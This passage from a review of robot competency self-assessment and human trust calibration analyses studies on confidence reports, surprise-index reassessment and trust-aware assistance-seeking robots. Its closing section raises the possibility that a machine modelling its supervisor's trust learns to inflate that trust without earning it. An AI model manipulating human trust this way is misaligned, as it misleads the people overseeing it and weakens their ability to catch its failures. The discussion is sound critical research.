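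Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. They point to two safeguards in the framework. First, the factors can be checked against each other. The outcome score is only as good as the plan behind it, and both computed scores are only as good as the model, so a low model-quality score should cast doubt on the others. Second, the standard comes from outside the robot, so the robot cannot appear competent by lowering it. They concede that this protection is limited, because most of the data still come from the robot's own version of the task.

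Neither safeguard would have caught the error in the example, where the score was wrong even though the standard was right. A check on the model might have caught it, but model quality is one of the factors whose computation is unfinished. The statistical tests that Israelsen and colleagues have in mind compare the model's predictions with records of real runs, and a truck entering a new road network has no such records.

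Their stronger answer is to test the confidence scores against results. If the robot states a probability of success before each task, an evaluator can compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A truck that always states 0.8 but succeeds half the time has a Brier score of 0.34, and it would have 0.25 if it always stated 0.5. The Brier score measures how accurate the stated probabilities are rather than how often the truck succeeds, so a truck that gets caught every time and always states 0 has a perfect score of 0.

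Israelsen and Ahmed compare a robot that can assess itself to a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking something like a vehicle's position. The filter computes a margin of error along with each estimate. Engineers can rely on that margin once they have tuned the filter and checked it against simulations and real sensor data. By the same reasoning, people should trust a robot's self-confidence only after similar checks.

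Israelsen and colleagues simulated one delivery by the truck on each of the 341 training networks, then plotted the successes and failures against the two scores. They had fixed the formulas before making the plot, and successes were more common where both scores were high. This is evidence that the arithmetic works when the model is right. But the outcomes came from the same simulated world as the scores, so the plot cannot show what happens when the model is wrong.

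Another approach is to list the assumptions behind the robot's design and have a program check each one during the task. Israelsen and colleagues doubt that this scales. A complicated robot depends on a huge number of assumptions, the checks could take more computation than the decisions themselves, and designers cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. A broken assumption also doesn't always cause a failure, since the gang's motorcycles might break down too. The researchers acknowledge that, with either approach, a robot can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. FaMSeC also assumes that the truck's perception is accurate, so a faulty sensor could give the planner wrong information without lowering either computed score.

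### Reassessment on the road

A robot can assess itself before, during or after a task. Only the assessment before the task has to rely entirely on simulation, and its scores can help a dispatcher decide whether to send the truck. During the run, the robot can compare what has happened so far with what the model predicted, or account for new information, such as a closed road. Afterwards, a complete record can show whether the truck needs better software or hardware.

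Repeating the full assessment at every step would take a lot of computation, because the work grows with the number of simulated runs and the length of each. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes that the robot reassess itself only after something unexpected happens. The robot measures how unexpected an event is with the surprise index, which is the total probability, under its model, of all events less likely than the one it observed. The index runs from 0 for the most surprising events to 1 for the least. When it falls below a threshold, the robot computes its confidence again.

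For instance, suppose the truck's model predicts that a stretch of road takes 60 seconds, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the truck takes 62 seconds, the index, which is the probability of a larger deviation, is about 0.69, and the truck doesn't reassess its chances. If it takes 75 seconds, the index is about 0.003, and it does. With a threshold of 0.05, a perfectly correct model would still set off a false alarm in about one check out of 20, but a much lower threshold would leave a moderately wrong model undetected for longer. The robot also computes the index only for selected parts of its state, because some matter more to its competence than others, so designers again have to guess where problems will appear.

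In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) apply this idea to changes of control. A robot's level of autonomy can range from full robot control to full human control, and the right level may change during a mission because the surroundings change, the robot is damaged or someone alters the task. They propose matching the level to the robot's competency. According to Israelsen and colleagues, a mobile robot on an exploration task combines the two measures by continually checking its model with the surprise index and making a new outcome assessment when the index is low. A low score on that assessment is a reason for the human to take more control during the mission.

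The surprise index does not require a road network or even a planner that solves a Markov decision process. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) tests it on a simulated spacecraft manoeuvre in which a program trained by trial and error chose the actions. The paper derives an exact formula for the index when predictions follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions, and finds that the index can indicate how well the craft keeps to its required orbit.

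This is the most direct response so far to the problem of the wrong model, because the index compares predictions with real events instead of with more predictions. But it only detects that the model and the world disagree. If the truck reruns its simulations from its new position with the same faulty model, the new score can be as wrong as the old one. The truck would also need to correct the model or treat the surprise as a reason to ask for help. Some errors also produce no warning. If the model wrongly assumes that the gang never sets an ambush, every step can go as predicted until the truck drives into one.

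## Operators who are told how confident the robot is

A confidence score is useful only if it helps the operator use the robot better. It could do so by bringing the operator's trust closer to the robot's competence, or by helping the operator and robot switch control at better moments. One effect can occur without the other, since an operator may take over at the right time without changing their general opinion of the robot.

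### Early and late failures

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) examined how trust changes when a robot that gives no sign of its confidence starts to fail. Participants operated a real robot on a slalom course and could leave the driving to it or switch to a shared mode with less autonomy. A second task kept them busy enough to need the autonomous mode. The researchers lowered the robot's reliability at preset places, either early, midway or late in the run. After every wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire at the end of each run.

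The drops in reliability changed people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. But among the factors the researchers examined, trust depended more on what participants had done than on how the robot had performed, which is a poor starting point for calibrating trust.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues searched the same data for behaviour that might reveal a loss of trust during a run. They counted 125 mode switches in runs with an early drop, 181 in runs with a drop in the middle and 94 in runs with a late one. Only 39 of these 400 switches followed a warning message. People mostly switched for other reasons, perhaps because they could see for themselves how the robot was doing.

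The evidence on how the timing of the drop affected people's reaction speed is mixed. In the original analysis, people took twice as long to switch out of autonomous mode when the drop came in the middle as when it came early. But among the switches that followed a warning, reactions were slowest after an early drop. The second result is based on at most 39 switches, so the first is probably more reliable.

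People who let more warnings pass before switching trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures cannot tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier mode. Another possible explanation is that people who stay in autonomy longer give the robot more chances to take a wrong turn and set off a warning. In either case, use of the robot would have been a misleading measure of trust in this group.

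A questionnaire given only after the run can miss changes in trust during it. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) also recorded trust during the run. They found that an early drop in reliability caused a loss of trust that did not show up in the final questionnaire. When people answer at the end, they give extra weight to the first and last things they experienced. Trust also showed inertia, as it had among Lee and Moray's plant operators.

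In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) measure alignment between an operator's trust and the robot's performance in real time. Ideally, trust rises and falls with performance during the run, and they count departures from this as over-trust or under-trust. An average over the run could miss these departures, since under-trust before a drop in reliability and over-trust after it can cancel out.

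### A signal during the run

The 2013 experiments also tested whether it helps to show operators the robot's confidence as it drives. *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, describes the design. Twelve people operated the robot without a confidence indicator, and two groups of eight each used a different kind of indicator. Participants had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects and finish quickly, while also reporting their trust and doing a camera task. Their pay depended on how well they did.

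With the signal, people divided control between themselves and the robot better, but their trust was no different. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Desai and colleagues conclude that the feedback changed the use of autonomy independently of trust. This makes sense if the signal works like a car's fuel light, prompting operators to respond to a low reading at that moment without revising their opinion of the robot.

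The result on trust is uncertain, however. Comparing 12 people with 16 can reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation. The groups also differed in average age, 37 without the signal and 22 with it, so part of any difference in switching or workload may come from the people rather than the signal. A summary of the same project on Grantome, a website that collects research grant records, even states that status feedback can improve trust.

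Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which would spare the operator a stream of reassuring readings. The drawback is that the operator cannot tell from silence whether the robot is doing well or failing without detecting it.

### A report before the mission

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the operator received a single report before each task. The 155 participants, recruited online, had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only the area near the robot and places it had already explored. Craters ended the mission, and debris threw the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could switch between automatic and manual control or abort at any time.

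In some tasks, one of the robot's five confidence phrases appeared above the map. For one group, the phrase came from the robot's own simulations, while for the other, the researchers drew it at random to imitate a robot that judges itself poorly. They also gave some participants a robot that followed its plan and others a robot that chose a random move half the time. Everyone did some tasks without a confidence report.

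Operators trusted the robot much more when it drove better, rating it about one standard deviation higher on reliability and capability. Both ratings were slightly higher with genuine reports than with no report, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A rise in trust would not have been the right test, because accurate reports should have raised trust before easy tasks and lowered it before hard ones. These changes would largely cancel out in a rating that people gave once for a group of tasks.

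The participants' behavior is more informative. The researchers subtracted the participant's number of moves from the robot's and divided by the total, which gives a score of 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the score is 0.6. The researchers call this an objective measure of trust, though it measures reliance. The score was clearly lower after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones.

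Genuine reports also modestly reduced failures compared with no report. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, and the test treats several tasks by one person as independent. Participants aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the failures they avoided probably became abandoned missions instead of successful ones. That can still be a good outcome, because a robot that stays out of a crater is available for the next mission.

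Some people let the robot drive even after it reported low confidence, and the researchers suggest looking for a bias towards automation. The bonus scheme could also explain this choice. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move. If a crossing takes 30 moves, perfect manual driving leaves 2 points, so participants do better on average by letting the robot drive whenever its chance of success is above 0.4. The robot's confidence was calculated from different rewards: 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a crater and −1 per move, with zero as the standard. With a 0.45 chance of success, the robot would report a score in the "bad" range, yet the participant would still earn slightly more on average by leaving it in control. A participant could therefore be right to disregard an accurate report, because the report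 and the bonus were based on different standards.

More worryingly, when the reports were random, participants tended to follow the phrase whether or not it was accurate. The researchers didn't test how many extra failures the random reports caused.

### A confidence level with every recommendation

A report before the mission can change how much people rely on the robot overall, but it cannot show them which of the robot's decisions to doubt. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill attached a confidence level to each decision. Their participants searched simulated towns of eight buildings with a robot that scanned each building first and called it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who encountered danger without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the town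 again from the start.

One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Some participants heard only whether the robot judged a building safe, while others also heard a confidence level, such as 78%, or a description of what each sensor had detected. The analysis included 140 people, who each did three missions with one version of the robot. The trust scores cover only trust in the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other figures are percentages.

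| Robot and explanation | People | Trust | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, verdict only | 31 | 4.31 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| Faulty, with confidence | 19 | 6.15 | 84.6 | 91.9 | 97.1 |
| Faulty, with sensor readings | 18 | 6.07 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| Always right, verdict only | 30 | 6.39 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 77.4 |
| Always right, with confidence | 23 | 6.18 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 94.7 |
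| Always right, with sensor readings | 21 | 6.57 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 91.7 |

Stating the robot's confidence seems to have made people's questionnaire ratings of trust less well calibrated. They rated the faulty robot about two points below the perfect one when confidence wasn't stated, but almost the same when it was, even though the faulty robot's camera was still broken. Yet people made much better decisions with the faulty robot when its confidence was stated.

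The table contains enough to work out roughly when people followed the faulty robot. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong. Let *a* be the share of right recommendations that people followed and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

- recommendations followed = (5/6)*a* + (1/6)*b*
- correct decisions = (5/6)*a* + (1/6)(1 − *b*)

When the robot gave only its verdict, people accepted about 78% of its good advice and 57% of its bad advice. When it also gave a confidence level, they accepted about 96% of the good advice and 28% of the bad, so they didn't simply become more obedient. Wang and colleagues do not calculate these rates, which are approximate because a death restarts the mission and changes how many errors a person meets.

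People who heard only the faulty robot's verdict did worse than if they had always followed it, which would have made them right in about 83% of cases. They had found that the robot made mistakes but couldn't tell which verdicts were wrong, so they rejected a good deal of sound advice. The confidence level gave the people who heard it a way to tell, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they could have settled on a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot when it was less than 75% confident. They also think that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful. This seems the best explanation of the high ratings, since it is reasonable to trust a robot with a broken camera if it gives adequate warning of its doubtful verdicts.

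This depended on how the fault worked. The other sensors worked properly, so when the camera missed a gunman, their readings could conflict with the camera's and lower the robot's confidence. In Lee and See's terms, the confidence level had good resolution. If a fault had misled every sensor at once, the robot would have given wrong verdicts with high confidence, and people following the same rule of thumb would have accepted them.

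Stated confidence brought no clear benefit when the robot was always right. People followed the robot slightly less often than when they heard only its verdict, though the difference was not statistically significant. Any doubt such a robot expresses can only lead people away from a correct answer. Participants who heard a confidence level from the faulty robot felt they understood its decisions much better. From a percentage, they could learn when to be careful, but not how the robot reached its decisions or that its camera needed repair.

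### The person's confidence in themselves

All these experiments test how a report affects the person's view of the robot. A machine's stated confidence may also change how people judge their own ability, though the evidence comes from a task without robots. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI program and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence in each of their own answers from 51% to 100%. The program was right on 80% of its questions and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

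People's confidence in their own answers moved closer to the program's while they worked with it. In the last 40 questions, after the program was gone, their confidence was still closer than at the start. Their accuracy had not changed. It made no detectable difference whether the program advised them, competed with them on equal terms or made the decision while they watched.

During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 participants were already overconfident but less confident than the program, so moving towards its level of confidence made them more overconfident. More accurate participants had been slightly more confident at the start (a correlation of 0.17), but accuracy and confidence were not significantly related in the later stages.

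Under the expected-value rule for a change of control, someone who is right 64% of the time should defer to a program that is right 80% of the time, which raises their accuracy by 16 percentage points. If their self-confidence drifts up to 80%, they no longer see a reason to defer, even if the program's reported confidence is perfectly calibrated. One version of the experiment used a similar rule that made the more confident party's answer the joint decision. The worse a participant's self-confidence matched their accuracy, the less accurate the joint decisions were (a correlation of −0.43). Part of this correlation may exist because weaker participants were both more overconfident and more often wrong.

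Li and colleagues had no comparison group whose program did not state its confidence, so practice or simply working with a program might explain some of the drift. They point out that some people who began above the program's confidence level came down, which a general rise in confidence would not explain. This is weak evidence, because people who give unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time anyway. Guessing incomes with little at stake is also very different from controlling a moving robot. The finding is still a reason to measure operators' self-confidence along with their trust when a robot starts to report its own confidence.

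### What it costs to adopt the robot's estimate

The opposite danger is that the person stops making an independent judgement. In a hypothetical set of hard cases, the task is beyond the robot's abilities and the person should take over. The robot fails to recognize this in 20% of the cases, and a person watching without any confidence report misses it in 30%. These figures, like those in the table below, are only illustrative.

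| What the person does | Hard cases that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| Judges alone, with no report from the robot | 30% |
| Adopts the robot's report | 20% |
| Acts on the robot's warnings and watches the other cases as carefully as before | 6% |
| Acts on the warnings, but misses twice as many of the other cases | 12% |

The 6% is 0.2 × 0.3, which again assumes independent mistakes. A person who accepts the robot's reports and stops watching misses more than three times as many cases as one who uses the warnings and keeps watching. Even blind acceptance is still better than having no reports, as long as the robot misses fewer cases than the person.

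A better report reduces the loss. If the robot misses only 5% of hard cases, a person who adopts its report also misses 5%, which is less than the robot and an independently checking person missed together with the poorer report. Continued checking would lower the figure to 1.5%, but preventing misses in another 3.5% of hard cases may not justify a person's full attention. Independent checking also causes more unnecessary switches of control in easy cases. If the robot and the person each raise a false alarm in 10% of these, again independently, control switches unnecessarily in 19% of them, compared with 10% if the person follows the robot alone.

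People in the experiments fell between these extremes. With the faulty scout, they still followed about 28% of the wrong verdicts when they heard a confidence level, so they used the warnings but missed some errors. In the grid world, even random phrases swayed them. A short online task gives people little chance to discover that the reports are worthless, and operators with more experience of the robot might learn to ignore them.

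Asking for a person's judgement before showing them the robot's may not be enough to keep it independent. Li and colleagues did this on every question, and people's confidence still moved towards the program's over the series. The drift was weaker when participants were told after each answer whether it was right, and in the final stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the program's than at the start. An operator can get that kind of feedback only by sometimes doing the task instead of always leaving it to a confident robot.

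## Machines that estimate their supervisor's trust before asking for help

The robots in these experiments gave every operator the same kind of report, no matter how much that operator already trusted them. A machine that also estimates its supervisor's trust can adapt to that person. Two groups of engineers have built machines that use this estimate to decide when to ask for help.

### An image classifier that asks for help

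*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the machine assesses how likely it is to succeed, estimates how much the person trusts it, and compares the two. If they differ, the machine tries to adjust the person's trust to match its capability, either by showing a confidence score or by asking the person to take over.

The researchers tested the loop on a program that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. For each one, the screen showed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label it themselves. They could ignore a request or help without one. Afterwards they saw the program's label and its confidence from 0 to 100, and rated their overall trust in the program so far. The person and program together scored 100 points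 for a photograph if the person helped when the program was wrong or did not help when it was right, and 0 otherwise.

A classifier of this kind is a neural network that gives each class a probability and picks the class with the highest one. That probability is the usual measure of the classifier's confidence, but training does not ensure that it matches how often the label is right. The researchers therefore trained a second network on top of the classifier to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one. On test images, its outputs were mostly close to 1 for correct labels and close to 0 for incorrect ones, whereas the class probabilities for correct and incorrect labels overlapped a great deal. The researchers call the classifier with the second network "Aware" and the one that relies on class probabilities "Unaware".

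In the first round of experiments, the program asked for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50. The threshold fell by 5 points if the program asked and the person declined, and rose by 5 if the person stepped in without being asked. This version used the person's behaviour instead of an explicit estimate of trust.

The second round added an estimate of trust. A neural network for sequences predicted the person's trust rating from the program's recent accuracy, its confidence, and whether the person had gone along with its requests. The predictions were typically within about 2 points on the 100-point scale. The ratings may have been easy to predict, because people were rating their cumulative trust, which changes slowly, and the screen showed them their previous rating. The network also required data on whether each label was right, which a machine in ordinary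 use often cannot get.

Another network then used the predicted trust and the program's confidence to predict whether the person would help. It was right about 83% of the time on data from the first round. Judging from that round's average results, people helped with roughly a quarter of the images, so always predicting "no help" would have been right about 74% of the time.

Both versions fit the program's requests to what the person tends to do, whether or not that is sensible, and neither measures a mismatch between trust and capability. In the first round, a nervous participant who kept stepping in unasked would have pushed the threshold up and received more requests, while one who ignored justified requests would have received fewer. This probably mattered little with the Aware classifier, because most of its confidence values were near one end of the scale, so moving the threshold from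 50 to 45 or 55 would rarely have changed a decision.

### What the improvement of about 40% measures

The participants were 16 engineers and scientists with AI experience at HRL Laboratories, the researchers' company. Eight took part in each round. Each participant worked through 50 images with the Aware classifier and 50 with the Unaware one. Both classifiers labelled 80% of the images correctly.

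The improvement in trust of about 40% reported in the abstract is a relative difference in people's own ratings of their cumulative trust. They rated the Aware classifier about 34% higher than the Unaware one in the first round and about 52% higher in the second. For example, a rating 34% higher than 50 out of 100 is 67. The 40% figure doesn't measure how often people relied on the classifier or how well their trust matched its accuracy.

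The experiment also had no condition without the loop. Both classifiers asked for help under the same rules and differed only in self-assessment, which affected both their requests and the confidence score on the screen. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of better self-assessment within the loop, but not what the trust estimate contributed.

People's behaviour in the first round gives a better idea of the benefit:

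| Average per 50 images, first round | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over although the program was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Person let a wrong label through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Final labels correct | 90% | 95% |

Almost all the remaining errors were wrong labels that people let through, so people were nearly always right when they labelled an image themselves. They could have labelled every image almost perfectly, but the score penalized unnecessary help. On these averages, a team with the Unaware classifier scored about 72 points per image and a team with the Aware classifier about 87. A person who never helped would have scored 80. People working with the Unaware classifier, which assessed itself poorly, therefore did worse than if they had never helped, much like those who heard only the verdicts of Wang and colleagues' faulty scout.

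The two classifiers were equally accurate, so if people rated only the labelling, at least one set of ratings must have been wrong. But people may also have given the Aware classifier credit for its warnings, as they seem to have done with the faulty scout.

### A robot that collects objects from shelves

The second system also asks for help, but its engineers derived the rule for asking from an explicit model of trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a simulated robot with an arm takes objects from grocery shelves and drops them into a bin. For each object, the robot either tries on its own or asks the supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. If it tries on its own, the supervisor can let it proceed or interrupt and take the object themselves.

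An object is "hard" if something blocks the direct path to it and "easy" otherwise. The robot's chance of success is 0.97 with an easy object and 0.75 with a hard one. The researchers set these values in the simulator and gave them to the planner, so the robot's self-confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process:

- **Hidden state:** the supervisor's trust, which is either high or low.
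- **Observed states:** the difficulty of the object and the supervisor's latest experience of the robot, which is good or bad.
- **Actions:** try or ask.
- **Observations:** the supervisor lets the robot proceed or takes over.
- **Rewards:** 3 points if the robot succeeds, −4 if it fails, 1 for a request and 0 for an interruption.

Succeeding and asking for help with a hard object count as good experiences. Failing, being interrupted and asking for help with an easy object count as bad ones.

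To fit the model, the researchers recruited 39 students and excluded six who did not pay attention or follow instructions. Each participant supervised 71 trials in which the robot asked for help at random. In the fitted model, people almost always let the robot try easy objects. With hard objects, they let it try 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low.

The next table gives the fitted chance that trust is high after each event.

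| Event | Trust was high before | Trust was low before |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Failure or interruption, easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Request for help, easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Success, hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure or interruption, hard object | 67% | 12% |
| Request for help, hard object | 100% | 13% |

Failure with an easy object damages trust more than failure with a hard one, and only success with a hard object has a good chance of restoring it. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that a request for help can repair trust, because the supervisor sees a cautious robot that avoids a likely failure. The evidence for this is weak. The estimated chance that a request restores trust is 13%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, which is almost the same as the 12% after a failure or interruption. There is better support for their finding that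 asking does not seem to reduce the trust a supervisor already has in the robot.

The researchers compared the model's hidden state with people's trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The model's typical probability of high trust rose with the rating, which supports calling the state "trust". However, nobody gave a rating below 3, so "low trust" in this model is milder than outright distrust.

### Why the robot asks one supervisor and not another

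Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. It asks for help with hard ones unless it estimates that the probability of the supervisor's trust being high is more than about 0.73.

For example, suppose the robot faces a hard object. If it tries and the supervisor doesn't interrupt, it gets 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. If the supervisor interrupts, it gets 0 points. Asking for help always gets it 1 point, so trying is better only if the supervisor doesn't interrupt. The table applies this calculation to two supervisors, one who probably has high trust and one who is equally likely to have high or low trust.

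| Probability that trust is high | Chance that the supervisor lets it try | Expected points from trying | Points from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1 | Try |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1 | Ask |

The robot's self-confidence is 0.75 in both cases, but its threshold for asking for help depends on the supervisor rather than being fixed. Counting only the points from the current object, and assuming that people's reliance stays the same, the robot should try with a fully trusting supervisor if its chance of success is above 0.72, and with a supervisor whose trust is certainly low only if it is above 0.90.

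The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.73 for the probability of high trust, the same threshold that the researchers obtained by planning over many future trials. The effect on future trust therefore appears to have little influence on the policy, although the researchers describe the robot as building trust by asking when trust is low. The robot asks because it would score nothing if the supervisor interrupted its attempt. Trying is the better way to rebuild low trust in this model. After an attempt at a hard object, including attempts that the supervisor interrupts, trust is high about 29% of the time, compared with 13% after a request.

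The designers chose that difference in score. The supervisor steers the arm to the object in either case, but the team gets 1 point if the robot asked and 0 if the supervisor interrupted. If both were worth 1 point, trying would always be at least as good as asking on the current object, and trust would no longer affect the decision. An unasked takeover may well deserve a lower score, since the supervisor has to watch the robot and judge when to step in, but the size of the penalty determines how much trust should affect the robot's decision. The robot also can only ask for a complete takeover, whereas the robot in *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) chooses between kinds of help, such as having the person take partial control or pick between options, by weighing how much each would reduce its uncertainty against the effort for the person.

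The policy can produce long runs of requests. The model starts with a probability of 0.82 that trust is high, so the robot tries the first hard object. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.57 and the robot asks for help with the next hard object. Each such request raises the probability slightly, and after four of them it reaches 0.75 and the robot tries again. Easy objects make no difference unless something goes wrong with one. If requests did not repair trust, which is possible given the large standard error, the probability would stay at 0.57 and the robot would never try a hard object again.

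The policy also weakens the protection that comes from having two estimates. A request for help is most valuable when the supervisor is too trusting to step in, but this robot mainly asks supervisors who were likely to interrupt anyway. That is right as long as the robot's estimate of a 0.75 chance of success with a hard object is correct. If the true chance were 0.5, an attempt would lose half a point on average, but the robot would still go ahead with a trusting supervisor, who would probably let it.

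### Comparison with a robot that ignores trust

For comparison, the researchers computed a policy based on the object's difficulty but not on trust. In the first experiment, people had interrupted 18.5% of the robot's attempts at hard objects, so trying was worth about 1.02 points on average. Asking for help was worth 1 point, so the policy was to always try. If people had interrupted more than 20% of those attempts, the policy would have been to ask for help with every hard object.

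Another 20 people then worked with both policies in random order, with 20 easy and 20 hard objects under each. The analysis covers 18 of these people. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the policy that ignored trust. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was 72.1 after working with the trust-aware robot and 66.4 after working with the other. Both differences were statistically significant. An additional experiment, in which people's pay actually depended on their score, gave similar results.

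The gap in scores is larger than the model can explain. A robot that tried every object without interruption would average about 81 points, and asking for help with hard objects instead of trying them would lower that average. Yet the trust-aware robot's median was 84. The simulator decided each success at random, so luck may have raised the score, or supervisors may have been better than the model assumes at stepping in just before a failure. The trust-aware policy may well be better, but its real advantage is probably smaller than 15 points.

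### A supervisor with a second task

In this experiment, the supervisors' only task was to watch the robot. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, kept the collection task and its points the same but gave supervisors a second task. On another screen, supervisors had to keep the cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds per trial, and they earned up to half a point if they did this quickly enough.

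This model has two hidden quantities, a continuous trust score rather than two levels of trust, and engagement in the tracking task. Engagement runs from 0 to 10 and is roughly a tenth of the person's tracking performance in percent. The researchers fitted the model to data from 11 students, who rated their trust after every trial. Apart from random fluctuation, trust after each trial is 0.92 times its old value plus an amount that depends on what happened in the trial. The table applies this formula to a supervisor whose trust is 7 and to one whose trust is 4.

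| Event | Change if trust is 7 | Change if trust is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | +0.20 | +0.44 |
| Success, hard object | +0.22 | +0.46 |
| Failure, easy object | −0.94 | −0.70 |
| Failure, hard object | −0.99 | −0.75 |
| Request for help, easy object | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Request for help, hard object | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Supervisor interrupts | −0.68 | −0.44 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that requests can repair and increase trust, because the model adds a positive amount to trust after a request. But the model also shrinks trust by 8% in every trial, and a request with a hard object makes up for this only if trust is below about 6.5. Average ratings in the experiment were mostly around 7, so for a typical participant a request with a hard object left trust about where it was, and one with an easy object lowered it. This agrees reasonably well with the first model, in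 which requests with hard objects preserve high trust and do little to restore low trust.

Asking for help also helps the supervisor with the second task, at least slightly. A robot that has asked stays still until the supervisor takes control, so they can finish tracking the ball first. If the robot tries on its own, they may have to look away from the ball to check on it.

Trust and engagement both make it more likely that the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object. With *T* for trust and *G* for engagement, the fitted probability is

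1 / (1 + *e*^(2.7 − 0.2*T* − 0.4*G*)).

A point of engagement therefore counts twice as much as a point of trust. If only the collection points for the current object are considered, trying is better than asking when this probability is above 0.8. That requires a trust score above about 3.4 when engagement is 8.5, and above about 6.4 when engagement is 7. When engagement is 5, even the highest possible trust score is not enough.

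The researchers' policy accounts for outcomes up to five trials ahead and includes the tracking points, but it follows the same pattern. The robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it always asks if the supervisor's engagement is below 5. At higher engagement, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as tracking improves. In use, the robot infers trust and engagement from the supervisor's interruptions and tracking performance, without asking for ratings.

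So this robot asks a busy supervisor for help less often than it asks an idle one with the same trust. This saves the supervisor work, but a busy supervisor may let the robot proceed only because they are not watching. Their reliance then offers no protection if the robot has overestimated itself.

Only five people tested the policy, so the results are no more than encouraging. Their median score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 with a robot that always tried the task itself. They interrupted the robot using the policy 16 times in total and the other robot 23 times, though some reduction was inevitable because a supervisor cannot interrupt a robot that has already asked for help.

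### When the robot misreads the person

All these decisions depend on how well the machine reads its partner. The shelf robot updates its estimate of each supervisor's trust using probabilities fitted to a group of other people, and it has no measure of how well they suit this supervisor. In *Robot's Self-Trust as Precondition for being a Good Collaborator*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) simulate a robot that learns how far to rely on its own ability to perceive its user and model their goals. They call this estimate "self-trust", and it differs from self-confidence as used so far because it concerns the robot's model of the person, not its skill at the task. They aimed to show that a robot with this estimate can keep its user satisfied even as its ability to read them gradually gets worse. Such an estimate could change the shelf robot's decision. Suppose the robot puts the probability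 of high trust at 0.9 but has learned that its readings of this supervisor are poor. If it gave the reading half weight by moving the probability halfway towards 0.5, it would get 0.7, which is below the threshold, and it would ask for help instead of trying.

### Raising trust without deserving it

A machine that models trust might learn to raise it without becoming more competent. Warmsley and colleagues respond that they do not want merely to inflate trust, and that the increase was a by-product of calibration. Their results give this some support, because both kinds of mistake fell by about half. If people had simply trusted the Aware classifier more, they would have taken over less often but also let more wrong labels through. Some of the extra trust was also warranted, since the program's requests helped people find its errors.

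The shelf robot's case is weaker. Its chance of success was the same with every hard object, so it could not tell which of those attempts would fail. Its requests depended on its estimate of the supervisor's trust. Supervisors rated the trust-aware robot higher even though it was no better at picking up objects. They may have valued having fewer failures, since a robot that asks more often fails less often. In the run of four requests after a failure, the model likewise predicts that trust recovers although the robot has shown no new skill.

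Neither system's decision rule rewards calibrated trust. In the classifier's second version, the rule comes from a network trained only to predict whether the person would help. The on-screen score rewarded people for relying on the program at the right times, but the network was not trained on that score. The researchers had hypothesized that trust would be higher, so they counted higher trust as a success in itself. Both shelf robots maximize task performance, measured in points, and trust affects their decisions only because it makes interruptions less likely.

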